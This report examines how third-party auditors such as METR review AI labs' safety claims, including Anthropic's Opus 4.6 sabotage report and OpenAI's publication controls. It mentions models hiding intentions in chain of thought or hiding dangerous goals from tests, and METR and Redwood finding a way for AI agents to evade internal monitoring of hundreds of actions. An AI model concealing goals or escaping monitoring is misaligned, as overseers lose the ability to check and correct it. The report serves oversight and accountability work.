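METR's follow-up questions exposed a possible error that it would have missed if it had only compared the full report with the redacted one. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

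Anthropic says it removed text from its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR found five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to protecting intellectual property, though METR said that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought Anthropic should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

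The redactions were probably a smaller problem for readers than the information that was never in the report. METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and dropped or softened some objections because of the private answers. For example, after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research, METR stopped questioning the change. Readers can see that METR withdrew the objection, but not the explanation. METR marked where private information had influenced it, but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece.

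METR also corrected the impression given by some of the public evidence. The report cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had initially said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

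METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was uncertain about one of the main claims in Anthropic's report, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole Opus 4.6 review. But it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact sensitive details but not block a review.

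### OpenAI's control over publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under one contract, an auditor may publish non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves it in writing first and the auditor reveals no confidential information without permission. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the auditor created or discovered by using them.

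Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date the auditor proposes to publish. A finding about an early version can therefore stay confidential after launch if the public gets a different version. OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only versions of its hosted models to the public, so findings about them would normally stay confidential too. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding may concern a model that few people still use.

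That excerpt also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the auditor tries to limit them. A legislator's invitation to give a voluntary briefing probably wouldn't qualify. An auditor bound by these terms would need OpenAI's permission to show a legislator an unreleased model's answers, even in private.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both are good reasons, since auditors make mistakes, a transcript from a helpful-only model may be dangerous, and a result published before launch can reveal a company's plans. But the contract already bars the auditor from revealing confidential information, and the separate approval requirement lets OpenAI block even a report that contains none. The published excerpts set no deadline for a decision and don't limit the grounds for refusal, so OpenAI could block an unwelcome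 finding or delay it until after the model's release.

The known redactions have been modest. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions.

METR (2025) also made one material edit to its account of reviewing OpenAI's gpt-oss tests. The account had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to METR's recommendation that it give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence of OpenAI's response.

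In June 2026, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check for confidential information, but a communications team also looks after the company's reputation, so requiring its approval is harder to justify.

These cases are only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress findings, because the public wouldn't see a report that OpenAI had blocked. Auditors may also hold back without being asked. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies, though it stands by its conclusions. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

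### The terms announced in late 2026

OpenAI's newer agreements with embedded evaluators give some auditors more freedom to say what is missing. The table compares these agreements with the earlier contract excerpts.

| Agreement | What the auditor may publish | What OpenAI may withhold | Can the auditor say that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts, November 2025 | Non-commercial research that OpenAI approves in writing | Anything confidential, and any report it doesn't approve | The excerpts give no such right |
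| METR and Redwood's trial, summer 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Apollo Research, November 2026 | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion | Yes, and it can explain how this affects the conclusions |
| Transluce, November 2026 | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI | Results about internal models, and access it refuses | It can report refused access and the effect on its conclusions |

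METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its internal monitoring system. According to The Straits Times, they told the public that they had found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. Withholding the details of the flaws makes sense, because someone could exploit any that remained. It is harder to see why the auditors couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions, since knowing only that wouldn't help anyone attack the system.

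Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might not know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

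The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired think this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. The ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts. But OpenAI still decides what is confidential, so Apollo may have to publish a conclusion that readers can't check. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting another auditor read the removed evidence and say publicly whether the redactions were fair, as Anthropic did with METR.
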